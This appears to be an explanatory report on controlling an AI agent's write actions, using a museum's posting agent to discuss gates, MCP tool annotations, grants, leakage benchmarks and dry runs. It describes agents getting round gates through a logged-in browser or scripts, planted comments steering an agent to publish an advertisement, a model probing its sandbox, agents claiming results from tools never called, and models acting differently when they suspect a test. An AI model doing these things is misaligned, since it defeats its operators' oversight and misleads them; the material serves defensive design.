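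An organisation can send all traffic from its computers through a gateway that decrypts and inspects it. According to PPC Land, such a gateway can link a request to a user and a device, read its destination and headers, and apply rules regardless of which client sent it. Some gateways can also examine the MCP method and its arguments. The network's administrator controls the gateway, but traffic from a laptop on a home connection may not pass through it.

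For publish_post, which request the gateway receives depends on where the tool server runs. If the server is on the museum's own computer, the gateway receives the server's request to the platform, but the MCP request never reaches the exit. If another company hosts the server, the gateway receives the MCP request but not the request to the platform, which starts outside the museum's network.

To apply rules specifically to MCP, the gateway must also recognise it. Cloudflare's *Detect MCP traffic in Gateway logs* suggests searching for "mcp" in host names, for a few standard address endings and for MCP's method names in the body of a request. A server with an ordinary name and address would show up only in the third search, which requires the gateway to inspect message bodies. Letting the agent's computer connect only to approved destinations is simpler, because the gateway then doesn't have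 to identify the traffic. This still fails if the agent can get around the barrier, and OpenAI's long-running model found a weakness in its sandbox after an hour of looking.

### The same post by another route

Suppose a curator has left a browser on the agent's computer logged in to the museum's page. The agent opens the page, types the announcement and clicks Publish. Followers see the same post as before, but the agent did not call publish_post, so a hook for that tool does not run. A hook for the browser tool does run, but it may receive only the position of a click. If the browser tool is built into the harness, an MCP proxy and the tool server receive nothing. The platform applies the curator's full rights instead of the limits on the museum's key. The AI Village agent sent its email to Pike in a similar way.

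The agent could also write a script that sends the post directly to the platform with the museum's key, and run it with a shell command. A hook then receives the command, which may contain only the script's name. The post again bypasses the proxy and tool server, but the limits on the key still apply.

| Position of the gate | Who can switch it off | What it checks when the agent uses the browser | What it checks when the agent runs the script |
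|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | The user, or an administrator for managed hooks | A click or typed text | The command, perhaps without the post |
| Proxy | Whoever configures the proxy or the client | Nothing | Nothing |
| Tool server | The server's operator | Nothing | Nothing |
| Platform permissions | The account's administrator | The curator's rights | The key's permissions |
| Network exit | The network's administrator | The web request | The web request |

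Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, measured how much gates miss when an agent acts through scripts. Of their 190 test cases, which were based on rules from programming projects, 114 involved a violation. Three existing methods that checked prompts or tool calls detected between 34 and 40 percent of the violations, and almost none when the forbidden action took place inside another program. The paper's system, also called ActPlane, detected 77.2 percent. It checks actions in the operating system's kernel, which controls every program's access to files and the network.

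That gain does not fully carry over to posts and messages. In a separate test with 361 workplace tasks, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 without ActPlane, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. The 28 it missed included harmful chat messages, which leave nothing for the kernel to detect, and changes the agent made inside online services through routes ActPlane did not monitor.

A gate's guarantee therefore has to specify which routes it covers. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists the ways an agent can cause an outside effect and includes a test for each that tries to bypass the gate. It makes no claim for any route that a deployment leaves out. This approach applies the old requirement of complete mediation to agents.

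### Why designers combine gates

A gate closer to the platform is harder to avoid but has much less of the information needed to judge a post. A hook can compare a 300-euro boost with the curator's request and detect that nobody mentioned advertising, whereas the platform receives only a valid order from an authorised account. But the user, and sometimes the agent, can change the computer the hook runs on, while the platform's permissions apply however the agent reaches it with that key.

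Zheng and colleagues deal with this by separating the writing of a rule from its enforcement. They examined instruction files from 64 software projects and found that 73.6 percent of the rules a computer system could observe depended on facts about the project or the current task, such as which command runs the tests. ActPlane therefore lets the agent, which has those facts, write detailed rules for the kernel to enforce. The agent can add restrictions but cannot loosen rules that were in place before it started.

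Millstone and colleagues use a similar principle in their proxy. The owner of the data sets the upper limit, and a second policy for the particular agent can only narrow it. If the possible decisions run from refuse through hold to allow, the result is the stricter of the two:

$$g=\min(g_{\text{owner}},\,g_{\text{agent}})$$

Suppose the museum's general policy allows publish_post, but this agent's policy requires approval for any post that mentions prices. A post about free admission then waits for approval. If the general policy refuses all posts, the agent's policy cannot override it.

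The same logic applies to separate gates along one route, since every call, including a harmless one, has to pass all of them. Yuan and colleagues found that Aegis wrongly refused 1.2 percent of harmless calls. Five gates with that error rate would together refuse about 5.9 percent of harmless calls if their errors were independent. Extra gates don't help if they are all on a route the agent isn't using.

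The museum could cover its main risks with a few measures at different points. It could run the tool server on a separate machine that holds the only copy of the platform's key, and give that key no permission to buy advertising. It could block the agent's computer from reaching the platform's website and use a hook to compare each post with the curator's request. It should also log the agent's browser out of the museum's page in case the block fails.

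## Which calls are stopped by default, and how is a write switched on?

The museum's gate, wherever it is placed, needs a rule for telling writes from reads, because default-off permission should stop only the writes. A curator could sort the museum's five tools in a few minutes. Sorting gets harder when the museum connects a server with forty tools from another company, or when one tool can be harmless or harmful depending on its arguments.

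### What the web's own labels promise

HTTP, the protocol browsers and other programs use to talk to web servers, has long had separate labels for reads and writes. Every request names a method, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to hand over data. Under the current standard, RFC 9110, a method is safe if the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. GET is safe, while POST and DELETE are not. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, adds that a server may still log a safe request or count it in its statistics, since the client did not ask for that change.

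The label is accurate only if developers build their sites to match it. In May 2005, users of the online organiser Backpack reported that their pages were disappearing. Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the blog of Backpack's makers, traced the losses to a new Google program that loaded the pages behind links before anyone clicked them. Backpack's "delete" links were ordinary links, which browsers follow with GET, so the accelerator followed them too. The confirmation prompt on each link was a script in the page, which the accelerator skipped. A login gave no protection because the program ran on the user's computer. One commenter wrote that it had deleted important sales leads from his company's database.

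Developers disagreed about who was at fault. The standard of the time said that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, replied that in internet standards this phrase allows exceptions for valid reasons. David Heinemeier Hansson argued in the comments on the Backpack post that many developers had treated pages behind a login as such an exception, because only people used to visit them. Others answered that a site which deletes things on a GET is broken. Either way, Google's program had relied on the GET label, which many developers applied loosely. Backpack's makers fixed the problem on their side by making the server refuse the accelerator's requests. This worked because the server, unlike the script in the page, handled every request.

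An agent's gate at the network exit could start from the same labels, letting GET through and stopping every other method. It would miss writes sent as GET, like Backpack's deletions. It would also block some harmless requests, because many programs use POST for searches too long to fit in an address. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) point out in *The HTTP QUERY Method* that it is hard to recognise such a POST as a search without knowing the particular server. Their standard, published in June 2026, adds a QUERY method for reads that carry a body. Until platforms adopt it, programs between client and server have to assume a POST changes something, as InfoQ (2026) explains.

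In the current version of MCP, the client sends every tool call as a POST, whether it calls read_mentions or publish_post, so the gate can't use the HTTP method to tell reads from writes. It has to rely on the tool's name, its arguments and whatever the museum has found out about the tool.

### Hints that come with a tool

An MCP server can attach four labels, called annotations, to each tool. A March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) defines them and gives the values a client should assume when a label is missing.

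| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing | Fitting value for publish_post |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes can destroy something, as opposed to adding something | True | False |
| idempotentHint | A client can safely repeat the same call | False | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True | True |

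The destructiveHint for publish_post is false, because publishing adds a post and removes nothing, and the protocol's maintainers advise server developers to set this hint to false for tools that only add. It is also false for boost_post and for a tool that sends email. A client that required confirmation only for destructive calls would therefore let an agent publish, advertise and email strangers without confirmation. The museum needs readOnlyHint for its default, and can use destructiveHint only to pick out calls that deserve extra care.

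Clients must treat an unknown server's hints as untrusted because the server's developer writes them and the protocol has no step that compares them with the code. A server can therefore label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. During the review of the original proposal, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for the protocol's C# library, is stricter, with a rule that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

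If an unknown server labels a tool as a write, though, the museum can safely act on the label, because a mistake leads at most to an unnecessary block. Acting on a read-only label removes a check, so it is reasonable only if the museum has grounds to believe the label.

Tool names have the same weakness, since the same developer chooses them. A gate can reasonably treat delete_post as probably a write, but a name like sync_profile is much less clear, because the tool might fetch the museum's profile from the platform or overwrite it.

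### Missing labels and wrong ones

Many servers don't annotate their tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 running servers from the official directory of MCP servers and found no annotations on 58.8 percent of their 2,766 tools. Almost every server annotated either all of its tools (72 servers) or none of them (122). In an earlier, hand-picked sample, 41.5 percent of tools had no annotations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) studied a different collection and found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools.

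*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) recorded the labels of 98,291 tools on reachable remote servers in July 2026. Of these, 65.8 percent had a destructiveHint, but a single publisher dominates the figures, and the hint has no meaning on a tool that is also labelled read-only. Only 12.9 percent of the tools had a destructiveHint that applied, and 3.1 percent declared a destructive operation.

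None of these counts shows how often a label is false. The July census called no tools, so it recorded only what developers had declared, and checking those declarations would require analyzing each tool's code. The closest thing to an error rate is for a program that searches source code for destructive tools. For *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), two people reviewed 40 software projects by hand and compared their results with the program's. Of the 319 destructive tools in the projects, the program had flagged 54, found 134 without flagging them, and missed 131. Many of the missed tools were hard to find because developers had registered them through another layer of software or generated them from tables.

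People seem to find the task easier than the program did. In a separate sample of 60 tools, only five classifications were in dispute, all for actions that the reviewers considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The study also estimates that about 90 percent of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server, so the museum can't count on an unfamiliar server to ask for confirmation before deleting something.

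Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* proposes that the operator of a curated directory inspect each server's code and confirm its labels. Stacklok sells software in this area, but the proposal is sound, as long as the operator repeats the inspection when the code changes.

### When in doubt, a write

If a gate cannot classify a call, it should treat the call as a write. This applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to labels. The values MCP assumes when a label is missing follow this principle, although clients vary in how strictly they apply them. Google Cloud's ready-made policy also follows it.

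MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a proxy that sorts calls into reads, writes and destructive calls, so an owner can permit each kind separately. The proxy treats a tool as destructive only if it is explicitly labelled that way, and treats a tool without annotations as a write. An unlabelled deletion tool therefore needs only write permission, although the protocol itself assumes that unannotated tools are destructive. An owner who switches on writes so that an agent can post might also switch on deletions.

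The rule also covers tools that the server's operator adds later, which stay off until someone at the museum has reviewed them. Changes to existing tools are more of a problem. A changed tool keeps its old class unless the gate compares its current description with the one the museum reviewed, and the code can change even when the description doesn't. The rule also blocks some tools unnecessarily. If the museum's servers resembled the random draw and the museum trusted every label, nearly three in five tools would still be off until someone had reviewed them, which would take a small museum perhaps an afternoon.

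Suppose the museum gives its agent two more tools. The send_message tool takes a recipient and a text. The read_messages tool fetches private messages, which the platform then marks as seen. A server update later adds another tool, sync_profile, which nobody has reviewed.

| Call | Class | Default |
|---|---|---|
| read_mentions | Read | On |
| save_draft | Change inside the workspace | On |
| publish_post, delete_post, boost_post | Write | Off |
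| read_messages | Write, because it marks messages as seen | Off until staff accept the marking |
| send_message to an address on the staff list | Write with limited reach | Off until staff issue a lasting grant |
| send_message to anyone else | Write | Off |
| sync_profile | Unclassified, so a write | Off |

Calling read_messages also marks the messages as read. The sender can then see that the museum has opened the message and may expect an answer, while a curator who looks only at unread messages will overlook it. Bicking's *Google at it again*, a complaint about a later version of the Web Accelerator, listed "read this message" next to "delete this" among the links the accelerator followed. HTTP's definition might still class read_messages as safe, because it concerns what the client requested and the agent asked only for the texts, but the museum has to care about what happens. The best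 fix would be a tool that fetches messages without marking them. If the platform offers none, staff could decide that the marking does little harm and leave the tool on.

The class of a send_message call depends on the recipient. A fixed annotation can't express this, because openWorldHint has one value for the whole tool, so the gate has to compare the recipient argument with the staff list. The list should contain individual addresses, since a group address may include journalists or volunteers. A working group on MCP annotations has on its agenda whether servers should be able to set some hints at call time. Recipients are easier to check than commands for a computer to run, because a command's text may reveal little about its effect.

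Whether a call should be stopped can depend as much on what the agent has already read as on the call itself. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, content from strangers and a way to send something out. If the museum's agent can read the membership list, read public comments and publish posts, a planted comment could lead it to publish members' names. Model Context Protocol gives an example of a rule to prevent this: block tools that reach outsiders once a session has accessed private data. Under such a rule, the gate has to keep a record of the session, and it may refuse a post that it would have allowed before the agent accessed private data.

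### Where the off switch sits

The museum can keep a write switched off by leaving its tool out of the list that the model receives. A model that has never seen a description of publish_post is unlikely to call it, which saves pointless attempts, but the server still has to refuse any call that does come. Since the July 2026 version of the protocol, servers can tell clients how long to keep a copy of the tool list, as Model Context Protocol explains, so a client may go on offering a tool after the museum has withdrawn permission. An agent that still has to announce the late opening may also try the browser instead.

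GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, but users have to find it and turn it on, and only about 17 percent do. For the rest, only the client, the credential or another gate can stop a write. Some of them need an agent that writes, so the figure doesn't measure how many forgot to turn the mode on.

Alternatively, the model can see the tool, but the gate refuses every call to it. The agent can then report which permission it needs, and the log records how often it tried, as with the disabled tool for merging code in Cloudflare's WriteGuard. However, an agent may keep trying after a refusal, as OpenCode did in Dhuri's experiment.

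Some servers block fewer calls and request the user's confirmation more often. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, said the July version lets the company's tools confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data. Harmless queries can then run without a prompt, but the server must recognise which queries would delete data.

The credential can also lack write permission, which matters especially for read-only modes. Suppose the museum's agent can query the ticket database through a server in read-only mode. The server might log in with an account that can change everything, and rely on its own check to reject queries that write. If the check misses one, the database makes the change, because the account has permission. Giving the server a database account without write permission fixes this, because the database then rejects any write the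 check misses.

It is better to block publishing with the gate than to withhold the permission from the key, because the agent sometimes has to publish and a gate can allow it for a single task.

### What a grant can specify

To switch a write on, someone issues a grant. It names who may use it and for which tool, and it can limit the arguments, the number of calls, the money and the time. The gate allows a call $c$ at time $t$ if

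$$\text{tool}(c)=T \;\land\; \text{args}(c)\in A \;\land\; n<N \;\land\; s+\text{cost}(c)\le B \;\land\; t\le t_{\text{end}}$$

Here $T$ is the granted tool and $A$ is the set of permitted arguments, including the destination. The agent has already made $n$ of its $N$ permitted calls and spent $s$ of its budget $B$, and the grant expires at $t_{\text{end}}$. A grant that leaves out a condition sets no limit of that kind. For example, "The agent may use publish_post" restricts only the tool.

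*The Human Gate* (Wang, 2026) describes how approval works in a commercial gateway made by TrueFoundry. An approver can permit a single execution or issue a timed grant for a particular requester, server and tool. The grant doesn't extend to other requesters who use the same tool, provided that the gateway can identify requesters reliably. Until the grant expires, later calls run with new arguments that nobody has reviewed. Wang recommends single approvals for actions that are irreversible or depend heavily on their arguments, and both are true of a public post.

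When an approver denies a request in this gateway, the denial applies only to that request. To stop an agent from ever making a certain call, the owner has to add a rule to the standing access rules. Forgetting to add it matters less when permission is off by default, because the write stays off after the denial.

The strictest grant covers one call with exact arguments. If a curator has approved "We are open until 9 pm this Friday", the gate can block a version that says Thursday. But someone has to read every message, which a museum that answers fifty questions a week about its opening hours may not want. For those replies, it fits better to limit who can receive them and how many the agent can send, such as ten a day, only to people who wrote to the museum first.

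### A grant that is too wide

Suppose that on Thursday morning a curator wants the agent to publish the announcement, and grants it publish_post on the museum's own page, at most twice a day, until the end of Sunday. This permits eight posts over four days, but the task needs only one. On Saturday the agent reads a stranger's comment containing a planted instruction and publishes an advertisement. The gate allows it because the page, the number of posts and the date are all within the grant's limits. If the grant had covered one call with the approved text and expired on Friday at 9 pm, the announcement would have used it up and the gate would have blocked the advertisement.

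Granting permission for a whole tool also leaves amounts and recipients unrestricted. In an example from *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by 100, so the agent has to list the standing orders and change order 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker may have planted text in the file containing the notice, asking the agent to redirect order 6, a Spotify subscription, to another account. Both changes use the tool update_scheduled_transaction, so a grant for that tool allows both.

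An exact grant for order 7 and the amount 1,200 would separate them, but the user's request contains neither number. The agent learns the order number from the bank and the amount from the file that the attacker may have written to. A grant issued beforehand could still cover only the rent order, forbid any change of recipient, and cap the new amount at, say, 1,300. An attacker could then at worst make the user overpay the landlord by 100 a month.

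### How much unneeded permission do gates leave open?

Researchers usually test a gate by planting attacks and counting how many succeed. But if the model ignores the planted text, the gate is never tested, and even one that allows far too much looks perfect. Sharma and colleagues therefore sent calls directly to the gate. They followed the reference solutions, step by step, for 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test set covering banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. Along the way, they submitted calls that the task needed and many that it did not, such as calls to unrelated tools, calls with wrong arguments and calls an attacker would want. This produced 10,471 tests from 3,551 different calls.

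They call their main measure over-privilege leakage. It is the share of unneeded calls that the gate allows, weighted by harm:

$$L=\frac{\sum_{c\in U,\ c\ \text{allowed}} w(c)}{\sum_{c\in U} w(c)}$$

$U$ is the set of unneeded calls. The weight $w$ is 1 for a reversible action that affects only the user, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. Suppose $U$ contains three calls that the museum's announcement doesn't need: reading old mentions (1), publishing a second post (27) and paying for a boost (27). A gate that allows only the reading has a leakage of 1/55, about 2 percent. If it also allows the second post, leakage rises to 28/55, about 51 percent.

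A gate that refuses everything would have no leakage, so Sharma and colleagues also measured the share of needed calls that each gate allows. They tested five existing gates. Progent has a model write a list of permitted tools and arguments for each task and revises the list as results come in. AC4A has a model write its policy once per task. CaMeL tracks where each argument came from. Permission Assistant uses a model to predict the permission decision for each call. The fifth gate is Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code. For comparison, they added a list of permitted tool names and a list of exact calls, both drawn from the reference solutions. The results below use Anthropic's Sonnet 5 as the model inside each gate. The last column compares how many tasks an agent completed with and without the gate.

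| Gate | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tool names | 35.5% | 100% | Not measured |
| List of exact calls | 0.2% | 91% | Not measured |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 0 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | −3.4 points |

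Restricting arguments as well as tool names makes a large difference. Even with the right tools for every task, the list of names left open more than a third of the weighted unneeded permission and would have let through 99 of the benchmark's 609 attacks. The list of exact calls would have let through one, but no owner can write such a list in practice because it requires knowing the solution beforehand.

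On the rent order, Progent and AC4A allowed the correct amount of 1,200, but would also have allowed 0, 0.01 and 12,000. CaMeL refused all four amounts, including the one the task needed. Permission Assistant allowed only the correct one, so a strict gate doesn't have to block more needed calls than a loose one. Progent and AC4A have almost the same leakage, yet agents completed 87.6 percent of the tasks with Progent and 50.5 percent with AC4A, so refusing needed calls doesn't by itself make a gate strict.

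Progent's result also suggests waiting until a task is under way to fix the details of a grant. When the researchers stopped it from revising its list during a task, leakage rose from 10.3 to about 16 percent, while the share of needed calls it allowed hardly changed. Narrowing a permission once the agent has found the right standing order therefore removed mostly calls the task would never use. For the museum, this would mean starting a task with publishing off and granting permission to publish once the text exists.

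The figure for Claude Code's auto mode needs careful reading. Anthropic designed the mode to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, so it allows many unneeded reads on purpose. It refused 1.3 to 2.5 percent of the calls that the task entitled the agent to make, fewer than any other gate on the same calls. Sharma and colleagues could test the mode only on calls that their agent issued.

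The order of the other four gates is uncertain. Their confidence intervals overlap, and in repeat runs with identical input, the five gates gave the same answer only 91 to 98 percent of the time. AgentDojo's own checks confirm just 27 percent of the labels for needed and unneeded calls, and the rest depend on rules that the researchers wrote. The gap between these four gates and the list of tool names is too large for these problems to explain. But the study could not show that a tighter grant prevents harm, because the attack it tested failed even against an agent with no gate.

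## What does a dry run do, and what should the agent be told?

A curator has to know which calls a task needs before writing a narrow grant. A dry run can identify these calls without sending any posts or payments. But product makers also use "dry run" for a setting in which every post and payment goes out.

### One name for two opposite settings

ai-tool-guard is a software library that checks an agent's tool calls against the owner's rules. With its dry-run option on, as ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* explains, the library still evaluates the rules but executes nothing. A call to delete a record returns a placeholder with the tool's name, its arguments and the entry `dryRun: true`. The option covers every tool the library wraps, so read_mentions would return a placeholder too, and an agent that has to answer visitors' questions would have none to answer.

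PolicyLayer sells a gate for MCP traffic. During a dry run, the gate evaluates the rules, logs what it would have decided, and lets every call through, according to the company's *What is a Policy Dry Run?* The agent receives the same responses as if there were no rules. Amazon's AWS uses a clearer name, log-only mode, in *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, which describes the gate in its AgentCore service for agents.

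Log-only mode is useful for an agent that already posts with permission. If the museum wants to add a rule against posts that mention prices, it can first count the ordinary posts the rule would have blocked. AWS counts the requests whose outcome a new rule would have changed, and recommends collecting days or weeks of traffic before choosing a threshold for a content filter.

Suppose, though, that a curator wants to preview the Friday announcement and switches on "dry run" in a product of PolicyLayer's kind. The agent publishes the announcement and pays for an advertisement. The log marks both calls as ones the rules would have refused, but followers have read the post by the time the curator opens the log. The reverse mistake does less damage. If an operator wants to test a rule on live traffic but picks an option that intercepts calls, the agent's work stops and the announcement won't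 appear until someone notices.

AWS has a LOG_ONLY setting for single rules and another for the whole gate. The gate's setting takes precedence, so when the whole gate is in log-only mode, even an active rule can't block anything. If the museum has an active rule against boost_post and switches the gate to log-only to try out the new rule about prices, it also stops enforcing the boost_post rule. It should put only the new rule in log-only mode. A log-only rule that *permits* publish_post has no effect, so if the gate refuses by default, the write stays off.

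Staff can find out which kind of dry run a product offers by having the agent publish harmless text to a page only they can open. If the text appears there, the dry run logged the call without blocking it.

PolicyLayer describes its log as directly comparable with enforcement, which is true of a single call but not of a whole session, because the agent is never refused in log-only mode. When the gate actually blocks publish_post, the agent may reword the post, give up or open the browser, and a log-only run can't record these reactions. ai-tool-guard can also replay a recorded list of calls against new rules, which carries no risk because no tool runs. The replay can't show how the agent would react to a refusal either, and it leaves out approval steps and rate limiters. If the museum relied on a rate limiter to stop a third post in one day, the replay would not show the limiter blocking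 that post.

### Three ways to simulate a write

In a dry run, something has to answer the agent in place of the platform. The simplest option is a fixed stub, which gives the same kind of answer to every call. The command-line programming agent architect works this way. Its read tools run normally, so the agent has real material to plan with. According to architect's *Dry Run*, each write goes into a list of planned actions, and the agent receives a result marked as successful with the text "[DRY-RUN] Would execute" and the details of the call. A fixed stub records exactly what the agent asked for, but it can't show whether the platform would have accepted the call or what it would have returned.

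The platform itself can also check a request without carrying it out, as Kubernetes does in its server-side dry run. For publish_post, such a check could reveal that the key has expired, that the text is too long or that the account has reached a limit. If a platform doesn't offer this, the museum has only the other two options. A successful check shows only that the request was valid when the check ran. The platform also can't validate a call that depends on an earlier dry-run call. It would have to reject an advertisement for the announcement, for example, because it hasn't stored the announcement. The check also sends the text outside the museum, which matters if it contains something confidential.

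The third option is to have a language model simulate the platform's response. ToolEmu used this method in 2023 to test agents for risky behaviour without building each tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) notes that ToolEmu's developers compared their automatic safety evaluator with human evaluation. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied the method on a much larger scale, to tens of thousands of invented tools for training agents. In its simulator, ordinary code first checks that the call has the right form, and a model checks whether the arguments make sense together and fit the current state, for instance whether a flight still has seats. If the call passes, the model writes a response based on that state.

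Castellani and colleagues tested the simulator against 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools are ordinary programs with predictable behaviour. The simulated response matched the real one in 151 of 161 calls, or 94 percent. Most mismatches concerned the order of checks, such as whether a tool checks the user's identity before or after the arguments. A stub that gets this order wrong would return a different error from the real tool when a call fails both checks.

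Producing a plausible response to a write is easier than correctly predicting what the write changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by giving them the state of a small simulated system, a tool call and the tool's code, and asking them to predict the response and the new state. When a call changed nothing, the models got the state right in 97 to 100 percent of cases. When it changed something, the best model was right 23 percent of the time and the worst 10 percent. The models got the state right in 36 to 72 percent of cases with a single change, but none did so in more than 4 percent of cases with five changes.

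The scoring counted the whole state as wrong if one field was wrong, even though some fields, such as the exact time of execution, are impossible to predict. The models also ran without their reasoning modes. But for four of the seven models, when a call made three or more changes and the predicted state was wrong, the response was still exactly right at least half the time. In those cases, neither the agent nor a curator who reads the transcript would see any sign of the error. Publishing a post probably changes several things, including the page, the post count and the followers' notifications, so a simulated platform may confirm the post and later return a page without it.

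| Simulated write | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed stub | The tool and exact arguments the agent chose | Whether the platform would accept the call |
| Check by the platform | A bad key, a malformed request, a limit already reached | How dependent later calls would go |
| Response imagined by a model | How the agent might continue after a plausible answer | What the write would really change |

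Simulated answers also affect reviewers. *Gecko* (2026) presents a system that tries out tool calls in simulation before executing them, and uses a model to judge whether the agent completed its task. The judge recognised 96.7 percent of successes with real tools and 91.3 percent with simulated ones. It recognised 87.5 percent of failures in both cases. These results suggest that a simulation is good enough for a first check of a plan, though the judge will wrongly mark a few more successful runs as failures.

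### A post that never appeared

Suppose a curator asks the agent to announce the late opening and spend 20 euros advertising the announcement. The agent has to call publish_post first, because boost_post needs the number the platform assigns to the new post. In a dry run, the agent's next step depends on what the stub returns.

If the tool returns "Dry run: not executed", the agent has been told that the announcement was not posted, but it has no post number. It may stop and report that it would have paid for an advertisement next, or it may call boost_post with the number missing. The curator gets the exact text of the announcement, but perhaps not the amount, the audience or the duration of the advertisement.

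If the dry run returns a false success, such as `{"status": "published", "post_id": 48213}`, the agent can continue. It calls boost_post for post 48213 with 20 euros, and the record contains both writes in full. But if reads run live, a request for post 48213 returns nothing, or a stranger's post with the same number. The agent may decide that the platform has lost the announcement and publish it again. It may also save a note in its workspace that the announcement is out, and this note is really saved, because a dry run doesn't normally simulate changes to the museum's own folder. When the curator starts the real run the next day, the agent could read the note and skip the post.

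Experiments on faulty tools suggest that agents struggle to notice this kind of error. In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models long shopping tasks and replaced some of the tools they needed. Some replacements returned an error message, and others returned a wrong value, such as "tuna" as the status of a refund. The models did especially badly when a tool failed without an error message.

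Gurram measured how a single silent error affects the outcome of a task. He intercepted the first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent then received a correct answer to a question it hadn't asked. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of tasks with a wrong outcome rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. Where the altered call ran without an error, the increase was 44.7 points. Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may check more carefully. Although a false post number is a different fault from a wrong city, in both cases the agent receives a well-formed answer that it has no obvious reason to doubt.

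The third possible answer is an error, such as "service unavailable". *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes temporary failures, which the agent should retry, from errors it can correct and from refusals, such as a missing permission, after which it should stop and inform the user. A stub that returns a temporary error can therefore lead the agent to repeat the post, though how often varies by model. When Woo and colleagues left a temporary error in the tool's result, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases, and one of those five never did. Repeats are harmless in a dry run, but they can make one intended post look like four in the record. On a live platform they can create real duplicates, because the first post may have succeeded despite a timeout.

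Switching to another route is the more serious response. *Agent-Diff* (2026) classifies how agents respond to errors in workplace software, including by repeating the same call, changing the arguments and switching to a different tool. In the benchmark *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), the desired response to "This tool is unavailable now" is to find a substitute and carry on. An agent that has learned to do this may try the browser after publish_post fails. If the stub covers only publish_post and the browser is still logged in, the dry run then causes a real post.

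### An honest answer or a convincing one

For a preview, it is better to tell the agent that the post was not published. The curator wants to know what the agent plans, and the agent can plan without believing that the post exists. The main drawback is the missing post number, but the stub can return a marked placeholder instead, such as "post-1 (planned, not published)", and the stub for boost_post can accept it. The record then contains an advertisement for post-1 at 20 euros, and no invented number can end up in a live request.

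architect's answer is only partly honest by this standard. Its text identifies the dry run, but the result also carries a success flag, and a program that reads only the flag would count the write as done.

The wording and position of the answer matter too. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models and found that the same feedback could lead to different actions depending on where it appeared in the conversation. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, they added a note after the failed call, describing the error and recommending a next step. This raised the success rate on explicit errors by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. The effect varied by model, and the researchers could not detect a gain on a second benchmark. The museum could still use the idea with little extra work. It can tell the agent before the run that the harness will record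 writes without sending them, and add to each stub answer that the agent should neither repeat the call nor try another route.

Whatever the stub returns, the curator should read the harness's record rather than rely on the agent's closing report. Gurram found that in 0 to 42.5 percent of runs, depending on the model, agents reported results from tools they had never called. Much of this came from a harness that let a model request an action and write its final answer in the same output, so the run ended before the action took place.

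A realistic response from the stub makes sense when the museum wants to find out how the agent behaves if it believes its posts are public. A "not executed" response to the first call shows the agent that nothing it does afterwards will have consequences. It may then become more careful because someone is watching, or less careful because no visitor can be misled. If the museum wants to test whether the agent would pay for a second advertisement after the first attracts few readers, the stub has to report that the first one ran. The test also needs simulated reads that match the simulated writes, and a workspace that staff delete afterwards.

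A model may recognize a dry run as a test even when the stub is realistic. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real session. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because they asked the question directly.

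It is less clear whether models act on the suspicion. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it was less likely to mention being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the scenarios designed to tempt it. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control simulated robots, found a similar pattern in its three open models. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24 percent of the episodes in which the model suspected a test were unsafe, compared with 39 percent of the others. But these figures don't show that suspicion made the model more cautious, and *SayDo* found that it had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, then carried out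 the hazardous instruction anyway.

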